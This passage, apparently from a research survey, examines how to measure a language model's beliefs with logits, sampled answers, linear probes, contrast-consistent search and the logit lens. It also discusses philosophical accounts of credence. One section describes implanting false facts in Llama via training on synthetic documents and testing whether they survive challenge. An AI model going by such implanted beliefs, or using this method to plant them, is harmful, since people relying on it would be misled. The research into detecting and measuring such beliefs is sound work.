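Logits and sampled answers had a correlation of 0.974 across 72 conditions (two model families, three training stages, three versions of each model and four groups of names). Low label mass did not make the scores useless in this case. However, each condition averages over many names and phrasings, so the correlation doesn't show how well the two methods agree about a single name. A high correlation is also easier to reach because both methods give high scores to real names and low scores to most made-up names.

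Two methods can be perfectly correlated even if their scores almost always differ. For example, one method might always give half the other's score plus 25 points. Here, the sampled answers were usually closer to 0 or 100% than the logit scores were.

Part of this difference comes from the formula for the logit scores. Nutter and colleagues include the full stop after each label word and correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If "real" and "fictional" are one token each, every answer has two tokens, so the formula takes the square root of its probability. If the full stop is equally likely after either word, this halves the log-odds, as a temperature of 2 would. The names stay in the same order, but every score moves towards 50%, so 99% becomes 91% and 1% becomes 9%.

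The results from sampled answers also depend on how the researchers count replies that the judge marked "unknown". The main analysis left these replies out. For made-up names on Llama, this removed 68% of the replies after ordinary training but only 29% after grafting. Grafting caused less drift by every calculation. The difference between the two methods was 60 points with the "unknown" replies left out, 44 points when they counted as denials, and 25 points when they counted as half. The logits gave a difference of 44 points.

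Measures that give the same order can still give different sizes for an effect. For well-known fiction on Llama, grafting reduced the drift by 31 points when measured with logits and 16 points when measured with sampled answers. These scores are therefore better suited to comparing training methods than to estimating how strongly a model believes, for example, that the Tyrell Corporation exists.

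### Whether an implanted belief survives a challenge

A model may say a claim is real when asked a simple question, yet abandon it when someone disputes it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. They tested whether the model used the fact in related tasks, whether it kept to the fact under challenge, and whether its activations resembled those for true statements.

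One false fact was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. To see whether the model used it, the researchers gave it tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. To challenge the fact, they either told the model that it had recently been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, or had another model argue against the fact over four turns.

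Beliefs produced by synthetic documents mostly survived these tests. When a persuasive system prompt stated the false fact instead, the model used it in related tasks but often gave it up under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that training a model on documents to accept facts stated in its prompt produced stronger beliefs than prompting alone, but these beliefs still didn't withstand repeated objections in a conversation.

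Claims that contradict basic knowledge were harder to implant. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find the error in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. A logit comparison on one question would have shown only one of these responses. The model's activations for such claims also differed from those for facts it had learned normally.

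### What a linear probe reads

A linear probe and a comparison of two logits have the same mathematical form. If h is the final hidden vector and w is a label word's row in the output matrix, then, leaving out any fixed offsets,

log-odds of "real" against "fictional" = (w_real − w_fictional) · h

The dot stands for the same multiplying and adding that produces a single logit. A linear probe computes

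log-odds of "true" against "false" = θ · h + b

Here the researcher fits θ and b to labelled examples, and h can come from any layer. The logit comparison uses a fixed combination of the activations, which training has shaped for predicting words. A probe can use a different combination, so it can detect information that has little effect on the next word. For example, a probe by Gekhman and colleagues ranked answers better than token probabilities did.

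Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) found another example in stories where a character may have a false belief. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while Noor isn't looking. When the character's belief was false, Mistral 7B correctly answered only 33% of questions about it. Probes on some of the model's middle layers identified the character's belief with over 80% accuracy.

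The gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because the probes' 80% also covers stories in which the character knows the truth. Mistral answered 95% of those correctly, so its average across both kinds of story was 64%. The 80% also comes from probes on the best parts of the network, while probes on most parts did no better than guessing. The probes had also learned from labelled examples, whereas the model answered without any.

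Nutter and colleagues trained their probes on the original model, using 1,600 true and false statements about subjects such as translations, cities and comparisons of numbers. They then applied the probes unchanged to the model after the document training. For each name, they scored two statements that imply existence, such as "Tavoxidine exists in the real world", and two that imply the opposite, such as "Tavoxidine is fictional".

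The probes confirmed that the training had made real and made-up names harder to tell apart. In Qwen, the difference in their average scores fell from 30 points to 10 after ordinary training and to 19 after grafting. Most of this change came from real names, whose scores fell from 76% to 60% "real" after ordinary training. In the logits, by contrast, real names had stayed the same and made-up names had become more "real".

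The logits and the probes therefore measure different quantities. The probes' levels are also hard to interpret, since they gave made-up names an average of 45% in the original model, even though that model almost always called such things fictional. Document training can shift a model's activations, so a probe fitted beforehand may become less accurate for reasons unrelated to whether something exists. Some evidence for this is that, with one system prompt, the probes' AUROC for telling true from false statements on unrelated subjects fell from 0.97 to 0.92 after grafting and to 0.87 after ordinary training.

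After ordinary training, the probes' scores for real and made-up names in Llama were closer together, but real names still usually ranked above invented ones. The difference between the average scores fell from 29 points to 11, while the AUROC for telling real names from all invented ones, including well-known fiction, fell only from 0.84 to 0.82.

### Contrast-consistent search

Fitting a probe normally requires statements that people have labelled as true or false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that doesn't need labels. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be correct answers to the same question.

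The researchers write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the model's activations for both versions. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". This removes the general difference between the two words, so that the probe doesn't simply learn to detect which word is there. The probe then gives the "Yes" version a probability p₊ of being true and the "No" version a probability p₋. Training minimises the average of

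(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything, because it is small only when at least one probability is close to zero. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.8 give 1.13. The final probability of "yes" is the average of p₊ and 1 − p₋, which is 0.85 in the first example.

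Burns and colleagues compared CCS with label-word scores on ten datasets. These are averages over five models:

| Method | Accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Label words | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| Label words, predictions balanced 50/50 | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Probe trained with labels | 83.7% | 2.4 |

CCS was more accurate than the corrected label words and about half as sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The test setup gave both methods some help. The balancing used the fact that the two answers were equally common. CCS can sort the answers into two groups but can't tell which group is true, because swapping p₊ and p₋ doesn't change the loss, so the researchers counted whichever assignment was more accurate.

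Another test put incorrectly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were hardly affected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's label words fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS scored 82.1% without the misleading examples and 83.8% with them. In this one model, the activations still contained information about the right answer even though the output had become less accurate.

However, the loss is low for any feature that reliably differs between the two versions of a question, whether or not that feature is truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS removes the most prominent difference, between "Yes" and "No", and relies on the next most prominent one being the model's knowledge, which it may not be. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, add that CCS scores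 aren't probabilities in the classical sense, because the scores for contradictory statements need not sum to one. Training encourages the scores for the two answers to a question to sum to one but doesn't guarantee it, and two contradictory statements written separately can both get a high score.

### Probes that fail on negation

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested whether probes trained with labels still work on negated statements. They trained probes on LLaMA 30B with statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions, and tested them on scientific facts. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. Their accuracy fell to between 37% and 41% on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

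About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored 50%. A probe that ignored "not" would have been wrong about each negated statement whenever it was right about the original, and would have scored about 18%. The probes scored between these figures, so "not" had some effect on them, but too little to match guessing.

More varied training data helped only partly. Levinstein and Herrmann added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated facts was still only 53% to 60%. They concluded that the probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in simple statements but not in general. CCS also failed to generalise in their tests.

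The probe's failure on negation resembles Kassner and Schütze's finding that BERT often fills a blank with the same word whether or not the sentence contains "not". But the probe's low accuracy is harder to interpret than BERT's answers, because the model might represent negation correctly in a way the probe didn't find.

### How context changes a probe's answer

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when other sentences come before the statement. One prompt starts with the question of which month has New York's shortest period of daylight. The question is followed by the claims that the statement "December is during the winter for New York" is correct and that answering with "June" is incorrect. The researchers varied whether each was labeled correct or incorrect and measured how the probability of the final sentence changed.

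They also computed the restricted distribution over "correct" and "incorrect" from the model's logits. When the prompt included a supporting or contradicting statement, Llama 2 7B's logits were right 80% of the time and the best probe was right 96% of the time. As in CCS, the activations contained information that the label words' probabilities didn't fully reflect.

But irrelevant text also affected the results. When Schouten and colleagues replaced the letters of the earlier statements with random characters, the logit score moved 96% as much as it had with the real statements. With an unrelated statement, it moved 90% as much. Even the score from the probe with 96% accuracy moved 52% as much with random characters and 58% as much with an unrelated statement.

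The directions that the probes found seem to play a part in the model's reasoning. When the researchers shifted Llama 2 13B's activations for a statement towards "false", the probability of the conclusion it supported fell by up to about 10 percentage points. Schouten and colleagues still think that current probe scores are not coherent enough across contexts to justify calling them a model's beliefs. This is a reason to repeat probe measurements with several prompts, as Nutter and colleagues did with their logit scores.

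### The logit lens

Researchers can also look inside a model without training a probe. A model normally applies its output matrix only to the final hidden vector, but the hidden vectors of earlier layers have the same length. The logit lens applies the matrix to each of them:

logits at layer ℓ = W · normalise(h_ℓ)

Here W is the output matrix, h_ℓ is the hidden vector at layer ℓ, and "normalise" is the rescaling step the model applies before computing its output. The softmax then gives the next-word probabilities the model would produce if it stopped at that layer. As with ordinary logits, the result depends only on the combinations of activations given by the rows of W, so the lens may miss information that earlier layers store in another form.

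Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, used this to study calibration on multiple-choice questions in many languages. They always took the model's answer from the final layer, but measured confidence as the probability earlier layers gave that answer. In English, the final layer was the best calibrated, but in most other languages a layer shortly before the end did better.

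The table gives expected calibration error (ECE), then AUROC, for two models on exam questions in 15 languages, including English.

| Source of the confidence | LLaMA 3 | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0.224, 0.641 | 0.244, 0.683 |
| Best single layer for all languages | 0.143, 0.714 | 0.176, 0.667 |
| Average of layers chosen for each language | 0.060, 0.729 | 0.114, 0.684 |

An earlier layer can have a lower ECE without having better information. If a model is right half the time and its average confidence rises from near 0 in the early layers to 0.8 at the end, that average will be close to 0.5 at some layer in between, which can be enough for a low ECE. Aya was overconfident in every language, and its AUROC was slightly lower at the best single layer, so this effect may explain much of its improvement in ECE. LLaMA 3's AUROC rose from 0.641 to 0.714, so its earlier layer did separate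 right answers from wrong ones better. Choosing the layers requires labelled questions, and choosing them separately for each language requires labelled questions in every language.

Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, applied the logit lens to three models that had to label English news articles as real or fake by answering A or B. In the upper layers, confidence rose above accuracy, then fell in the last few layers. On one dataset, LLaMA 3 8B ended with 86.9% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.016. On GossipCop, a harder collection of celebrity news, it ended with 59.6% accuracy and an ECE of 0.173.

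This good calibration depended on the style of the articles. The researchers also tested versions in which a language model had rewritten fake articles in the style of CNN or the New York Times, and real ones in the style of tabloids like the National Enquirer. The rewriting was meant to preserve whether each article was true. Across the three models and three datasets, accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original level, and ECE rose by 0.23 to 0.35. Confidence stayed high, so the correction in the last layers no longer worked. In a separate test, sensational and emotional rewrites caused nearly all the damage, while neutral ones had little effect.

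Singh and colleagues also found that accuracy was near zero until about layer 22 of 32, although guessing between two options would be right half the time. In the middle layers, the most probable token was often an ordinary word instead of "A" or "B", which counted as an error, so the near-zero accuracy doesn't mean that these layers gave the wrong verdict a higher probability than the right one. Rescaling the probabilities of "A" and "B" would produce a verdict at every layer, but in the middle layers it would often be based on two tokens that the lens ranks below ordinary words.

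## Whether a token probability is a degree of belief

In the previous section, logits and linear probes gave different scores for the same names. To decide which score is closer to what the model believes, we need to know what a degree of belief would be in a language model. Philosophers attach degrees of belief, or credences, to propositions, the contents of whole sentences such as "Paris is in France", while a token probability attaches only to a word or word fragment.

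In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) propose the Minimal Assent Connection, a rule for deriving a model's degrees of belief from its token probabilities.

### The Minimal Assent Connection

The rule starts from the question "Is it the case that p?", where p can be any proposition. The more strongly a model believes p, the more likely it should be to answer "yes". Hofweber and colleagues give two reasons why the simplest measure of credence, the probability of "yes", is too low.

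One is that the model can agree in other words, such as "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". They therefore add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, which gives the assent probability as(p), and do the same for all the ways of disagreeing, which gives ds(p). The other reason is that the model may do neither, for example by replying that it can't discuss such matters. They leave these replies out by taking a ratio:

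cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.40, other ways of agreeing 0.10, "no" 0.10 and other ways of disagreeing 0.05. The remaining 0.35 goes to replies that do neither. The credence is the probability of agreeing divided by the probability of either agreeing or disagreeing, which is 0.50/0.65, or 0.77. Nobody can list every way of agreeing, so in practice Hofweber and colleagues would use the restricted distribution over two label words, "yes" and "no", which gives 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. Each model has to be tested to see how close this ratio comes to the full one.

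Under this rule, phrases that describe the model's own certainty, such as "I am quite sure that p", don't count as separate ways of agreeing. A model should say it is certain only if its credence is high, and we couldn't test whether it does if such phrases helped to determine the credence. The rule also measures only "revealed belief", so it fails for a model that can lie. It gives the strength of a belief only if the model has beliefs.

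Hofweber and colleagues argue that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. If you are not a chef, believing that you are one is defective, but imagining it is not. A base model's internal states can represent the world wrongly without being defective, as long as they help to predict text, so on this view base models generally have no beliefs. Models trained to be truthful may have them, although the researchers concede that human raters can reward only what they think is true.

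The formula doesn't require the credences in p and not-p to sum to one. Hofweber and colleagues treat summing to one as a norm of rationality, since people with incoherent credences still have credences. They justify the norm with an argument by the philosopher James Joyce. If someone has credences of 0.8 in p and 0.6 in not-p, the sum of the squared errors is 0.40 if p is true and 0.80 if it is false. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the sums would be 0.32 and 0.72, which is better in both cases. Anyone who aims at the truth therefore has a reason to be coherent. A base model trained on text that contradicts itself isn't subject to this norm, and it could give both p and not-p more than one half.

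### Tokens that neither affirm nor deny

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use the term "bridge principle" for a rule that links token probabilities to credences. They consider and reject three such principles, using the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* as an example. The simple principle uses the probability of "yes", and the additive principle adds the probabilities of its synonyms. The normalised principle divides that sum by the total probability of all affirmations and denials, as the Minimal Assent Connection does.

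They reject the first two for much the same reasons as Hofweber and colleagues. They argue that the normalised principle fails because of words like "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure". The principle keeps "yes" and "no" because they express an attitude to the claim, and drops words like "triangle" because they don't. But "unsure" also expresses an attitude, so there is no good reason to drop it.

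Dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" can hide much of a model's uncertainty. Suppose one model gives "yes" 0.80 and "no" 0.20, while another gives "yes" 0.08, "no" 0.02 and "unsure" 0.90. The result is 0.80 for both, although the second model would answer "unsure" 90% of the time. If a model tends to hedge when it is uncertain, its remaining "yes" and "no" replies will overstate its confidence.

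Including the hedges creates a different problem. If "yes" has a probability of 0.70 and "probably" has 0.12, we have to account for both how likely each word is and how much confidence it expresses. We could treat "probably" as a credence of 0.7 and take a weighted average, but the result would depend on the credence we chose. Wagner and Abend raise the same difficulty for methods that group replies by meaning, since "probably heads" doesn't fully belong in the same group as "heads".

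The wording of the question also matters, because a model can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" Basing a bridge principle on only one of these questions would therefore be arbitrary. Averaging over paraphrases reduces this dependence, but somebody has to choose the paraphrases, and Keeling and Street think such a method would need its own justification. They are less worried about temperature. The value used in training, normally 1, is a natural choice because the model learned its probabilities at that setting.

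Adding up the probabilities of synonyms and renormalising therefore accounts, in principle, for the many ways to say yes and for irrelevant words, but not for hedges or rewording. It also doesn't show that the resulting number is a credence, which Keeling and Street understand as a mental state that helps to cause behaviour. They find it plausible that models have such states, but consider the evidence inconclusive. A probe that separates true statements from false ones shows that the activations contain information about truth, but it would also work if the model had desires that happened to line up with the truth.

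### Four conditions for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask what conditions a model's internal state must meet to be usefully called a belief. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect winnings and may not want them, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for a representation of truth in the model's activations instead. They propose four conditions for such a representation, each of which can hold to a greater or lesser degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

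The conditions were meant for probes, but they also apply to logits, since the log-odds of "yes" against "no" are a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden vector.

Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. Otherwise, beliefs couldn't help explain why the model performs well. Token probabilities often meet this condition, as they did for the large base models that Kadavath and colleagues tested on exam questions. But accuracy alone proves little, because readings that tracked what most Westerners accept, rather than what is true, would also be right on nearly every question with a settled answer.

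Coherent readings of a model's beliefs should follow the laws of probability, stay the same when a claim is reworded, and extend to combinations of claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Token probabilities do poorly by these standards. BERT's probabilities for "fly" after "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" summed to 1.35, when the probabilities of a claim and its negation should sum to 1. Its answers also often changed when researchers reworded the prompt.

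Uniformity requires the same method of reading beliefs to work across subjects. The Minimal Assent Connection uses the same formula for every proposition, but this doesn't guarantee that a probability of 0.8 means the same thing in every subject. For example, the temperature that best corrects a model's probabilities differs between datasets.

The condition of use, that a belief should help determine what the model writes together with its other information, is the hardest for logits to meet. Researchers can test this for an internal representation by changing it from "true" to "false" and checking whether the model's answers get worse. Raising the logit of "yes" also changes the output, but this isn't evidence of belief, because raising any token's logit makes the model more likely to print that token. A better test is whether the logits predict the model's behaviour in other tasks, such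 as the smart-oven task that Slocum and colleagues used. At best, then, logits can be used to measure a belief that is represented earlier in the network.

### Text, answers and events

Wagner and Abend have a more basic objection, which would remain even if we could sort every reply perfectly into yes and no. Their biased coin from the first section lands heads 60% of the time, but the correct probability for the token "heads" depends on whether the model should predict text, give the best single answer or estimate the probability of the event.

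They explain the difference by imagining the person whose words the model predicts. If the prompt implies that this person saw the toss and always reports it faithfully, "heads" should have a probability of 0.6. If it implies that the person has to guess, "heads" should have a probability of 1, because a sensible guesser always picks the more likely side. The probability of guessing "heads" would match the probability of the coin landing heads only if the person knew that probability and chose at random in proportion to it, which no one trying to be right would do.

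Text can also be misleading about things that everyone can see. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards calling bananas green, presumably because writers rarely mention the colour of a yellow one. Common false beliefs have a similar effect. In a 2022 survey, about 10% of American adults said the Earth was flat. A well-informed model shouldn't give that claim a probability of 0.1, because matching the survey is only a success when estimating public opinion.

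This creates a dilemma for the Minimal Assent Connection. A person with a credence of 0.7 in p who can answer "Is it the case that p?" only with yes or no will say yes every time. Hofweber and colleagues attribute beliefs mainly to models trained to answer truthfully, but this training also pushes the probability of the best answer towards 1. Base models have more graded probabilities, but on Hofweber and colleagues' account they generally have no beliefs.

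An idealised calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a base model can't tell the questions in some group apart, "yes" is right for 70% of them, and the model gives "yes" 0.70. A developer then rewards each right answer with 1 point and each wrong one with 0, and subtracts a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the base model's distribution. With the usual penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best possible log-odds are

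new log-odds = old log-odds + (0.7 − 0.3) / β

If β is 0.1, the log-odds rise from 0.85 to 4.85, so the probability of "yes" goes from 0.70 to 0.99 even though the questions are the same.

Wagner and Abend therefore call it a category error to describe such a model as overconfident, since nobody should have expected its answer probabilities to match its accuracy. Their argument explains why the probabilities are too high, but the probabilities are still informative. In the calculation, a group for which "yes" is right 55% of the time ends up at 0.77, and groups for which "yes" is more often right still get higher probabilities. The argument is also weaker for base models on quiz questions. When most writers know an answer and state it correctly, how often an answer appears in the text nearly matches its chance of being right.

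### Asking for the probability

Wagner and Abend instead propose second-order prediction, in which the model writes out a probability as its answer. A model aiming for accuracy about the coin should then write "60%", because that is the correct answer.

Wagner and Abend acknowledge that current models are often bad at stating probabilities in writing. The written probabilities can be poorly calibrated, and someone has to check that they sum to one. A model can list probabilities for the two sides of a coin, but not for every story it might tell. They see these as limits of the model's knowledge and reasoning that better training could reduce, whereas they think a token probability has the wrong target. They also suggest that a model could use its reasoning to build an explicit statistical model and calculate the probability from that.

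Keeling and Street doubt that the percentage a model writes when asked how confident it is reveals a credence. The model draws that percentage at random from several it might have written, so a single answer can be unrepresentative. Repeating the question shows the spread of answers, but they know of no mechanism that would make the spread track a credence.

Hofweber and colleagues also distinguish a credence from a belief about a probability. Someone who is almost certain that a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads has a credence near 1 in a claim about chance. Second-order prediction is suited to finding beliefs of this kind. Whether Fincher directed *Fight Club* is not a matter of chance, so a written "95%" can only be a report of the model's confidence.

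### Claims and their negations

Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested whether models' probabilities are coherent. They collected 517 unsettled claims, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. To each claim they added a negation, a more specific version that should be less probable, and a more general version that should be more probable.

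The researchers asked seven models for a confidence between 0% and 100%, and averaged five written answers. For two OpenAI models, they also used the logits. They took the five most probable tokens at the position of the number and averaged the numbers, weighted by their probabilities. In their example, 95 has a probability of 0.803 and 90 has 0.179, and the average over all five tokens is 94. This method uses the probabilities of the confidence levels the model could state, rather than those of "yes" and "no", so it tests the Minimal Assent Connection only indirectly.

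| | GPT-4o-mini, written | GPT-4o-mini, logits | GPT-4o, written | GPT-4o, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and negation miss 100% by over 5 points | 76.6% | 72.9% | 82% | 75% |
| … by over 10 points | 52.9% | 54.9% | 59% | 58% |
| … by over 15 points | 44.6% | 44.1% | 46% | 52% |
| Specific version rated lower | 62.7% | 71.2% | 66% | 76% |
| General version rated higher | 77.1% | 82.5% | 74% | 83% |

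The sums were about as far from 100% with the logits as with the written answers, so random sampling can't be the main cause of the incoherence. The GPT-4o figures come from only 100 claims. The logits gave the correct order for the specific and general versions more often, perhaps partly because ties counted as errors and a weighted average seldom produces an exact tie.

The two kinds of test catch different faults. A model that assigned 50% to every statement would pass the negation test and fail every ordering test.

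### Four models and 101 animals

In *Depth or Description?*, Sengupta (2026) compared token probabilities with facts outside the model. Qwen, GLM, Nemotron and Gemma answered yes-or-no questions about 15 attributes of 101 animals. Sengupta rescaled the probabilities of the permitted answers, combined the four models and scored the result by log loss, which is cross-entropy with the correct answer in place of the next token.

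| Source of the probability | Log loss |
|---|---|
| Frequency among other animals of the same class | 0.25 |
| Token probabilities, four models combined | 0.30 |
| Stated percentages, four models combined | 0.51 |
| Base rate among the other animals | 0.57 |
| Always 50% | 0.69 |
| Token probabilities with no animal named | 0.76 |

The token probabilities clearly contained information about the named animals. But they did no better, within the margin of error, than someone who knew only whether each animal was a mammal, a bird and so on. The stated percentages led to nearly as many right answers, 87.9% compared with 88.7%, but had a much higher log loss, because the models wrote exactly 0 or 100 in 89% to 99% of cases and log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. This result goes against Wagner and Abend's recommendation, at least for settled facts and these models.

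The token probabilities were often miscalibrated. Gemma's log loss was 0.693, the same as for always predicting 50%, but it fell to 0.261 when Sengupta divided the logits by about 6.5. Gemma's raw scores were therefore informative, but its probabilities were far too extreme. The combined score was instead too low for "yes" at every level, and attributes with a score near 0.45 were present 78% of the time. Dividing the logits by a temperature can't correct this, because it never moves a probability across 50%.

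Sengupta also tested whether token probabilities predict a model's own answers. Qwen and GLM answered yes-or-no questions about 111 things, such as an otter or a calendar. A count of a model's answers in six earlier requests predicted its later answers better than its token probabilities did. The log loss was 0.06 lower for Qwen and 0.24 lower for GLM. The token probabilities came from a different prompt, which may explain part of the gap. But a degree of belief should influence what a model says under both prompts, so the result is evidence against treating these token probabilities as degrees of belief.

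The log-probabilities weren't always repeatable. When Sengupta repeated requests at temperature 0, 33% of GLM's and 43% of Gemma's changed, while Qwen's and Nemotron's stayed the same.

### Incoherent beliefs or faulty readings

When the readings for a claim and its negation sum to 1.4, the model may have incoherent beliefs, or the method may misread coherent ones. If the Minimal Assent Connection defines what a credence is, a misreading can come only from errors in the approximation, such as a missing synonym. If the rule instead measures a state that exists independently, as Keeling and Street assume, the reading can be wrong even without such errors.

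Comparing the readings for a claim and its negation can reveal a bias toward one answer word. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in p and 0.3 in not-p, but a preference for the word "yes" adds 1 to the log-odds of "yes" on every question. The readings are then 0.86 and 0.54, which sum to 1.40 instead of 1. For a claim with a credence of 0.95, the same preference produces readings that sum to 1.11. In both cases, the log-odds for the claim and its negation add up to 2. If this total is the same for all claims, label bias is a good explanation, and subtracting half the total from each log-odds reading restores coherence. A fixed preference for "yes" can't be the whole cause if the total varies widely.

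The negation test misses a faulty temperature. If a reading doubles all the log-odds, credences of 0.7 in a claim and 0.3 in its negation become 0.84 and 0.16, which still sum to one. A test with three options would reveal the error. If exactly one of three claims is true and the model has a credence of one third in each, doubling the log-odds gives 0.2 for each, which sums to 0.6. This is a practical reason to require, as Herrmann and Levinstein do, that coherence extend to combinations of claims.

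Using several methods can help separate the two explanations. Yes-or-no questions, written percentages and probes have different weaknesses, so the same contradiction in all three would be hard to attribute to one method. Researchers could also change the model's internal representation of a claim and check whether the readings for the claim and its negation move in opposite directions.

The training text is another source of incoherence. Hofweber and colleagues point out that a model trained on contradictory text and then trained to be truthful faces conflicting demands, so its contradictions may come from learning the text well. They describe a related experiment in which researchers trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text and controlled the amount of contradiction in it. The model's probabilities followed the degree of incoherence in the text. Hofweber and colleagues take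 this as a sign that norms of rationality have some effect, but a model that only predicted text would show the same pattern.

A stronger test would be to train a model on text known to be consistent and then compare its token probabilities with its choices in other tasks. If the probabilities contradicted each other but the choices were consistent, the mistake would be in treating token probabilities as degrees of belief. If the choices showed the same contradictions, the model's beliefs would more probably be incoherent.
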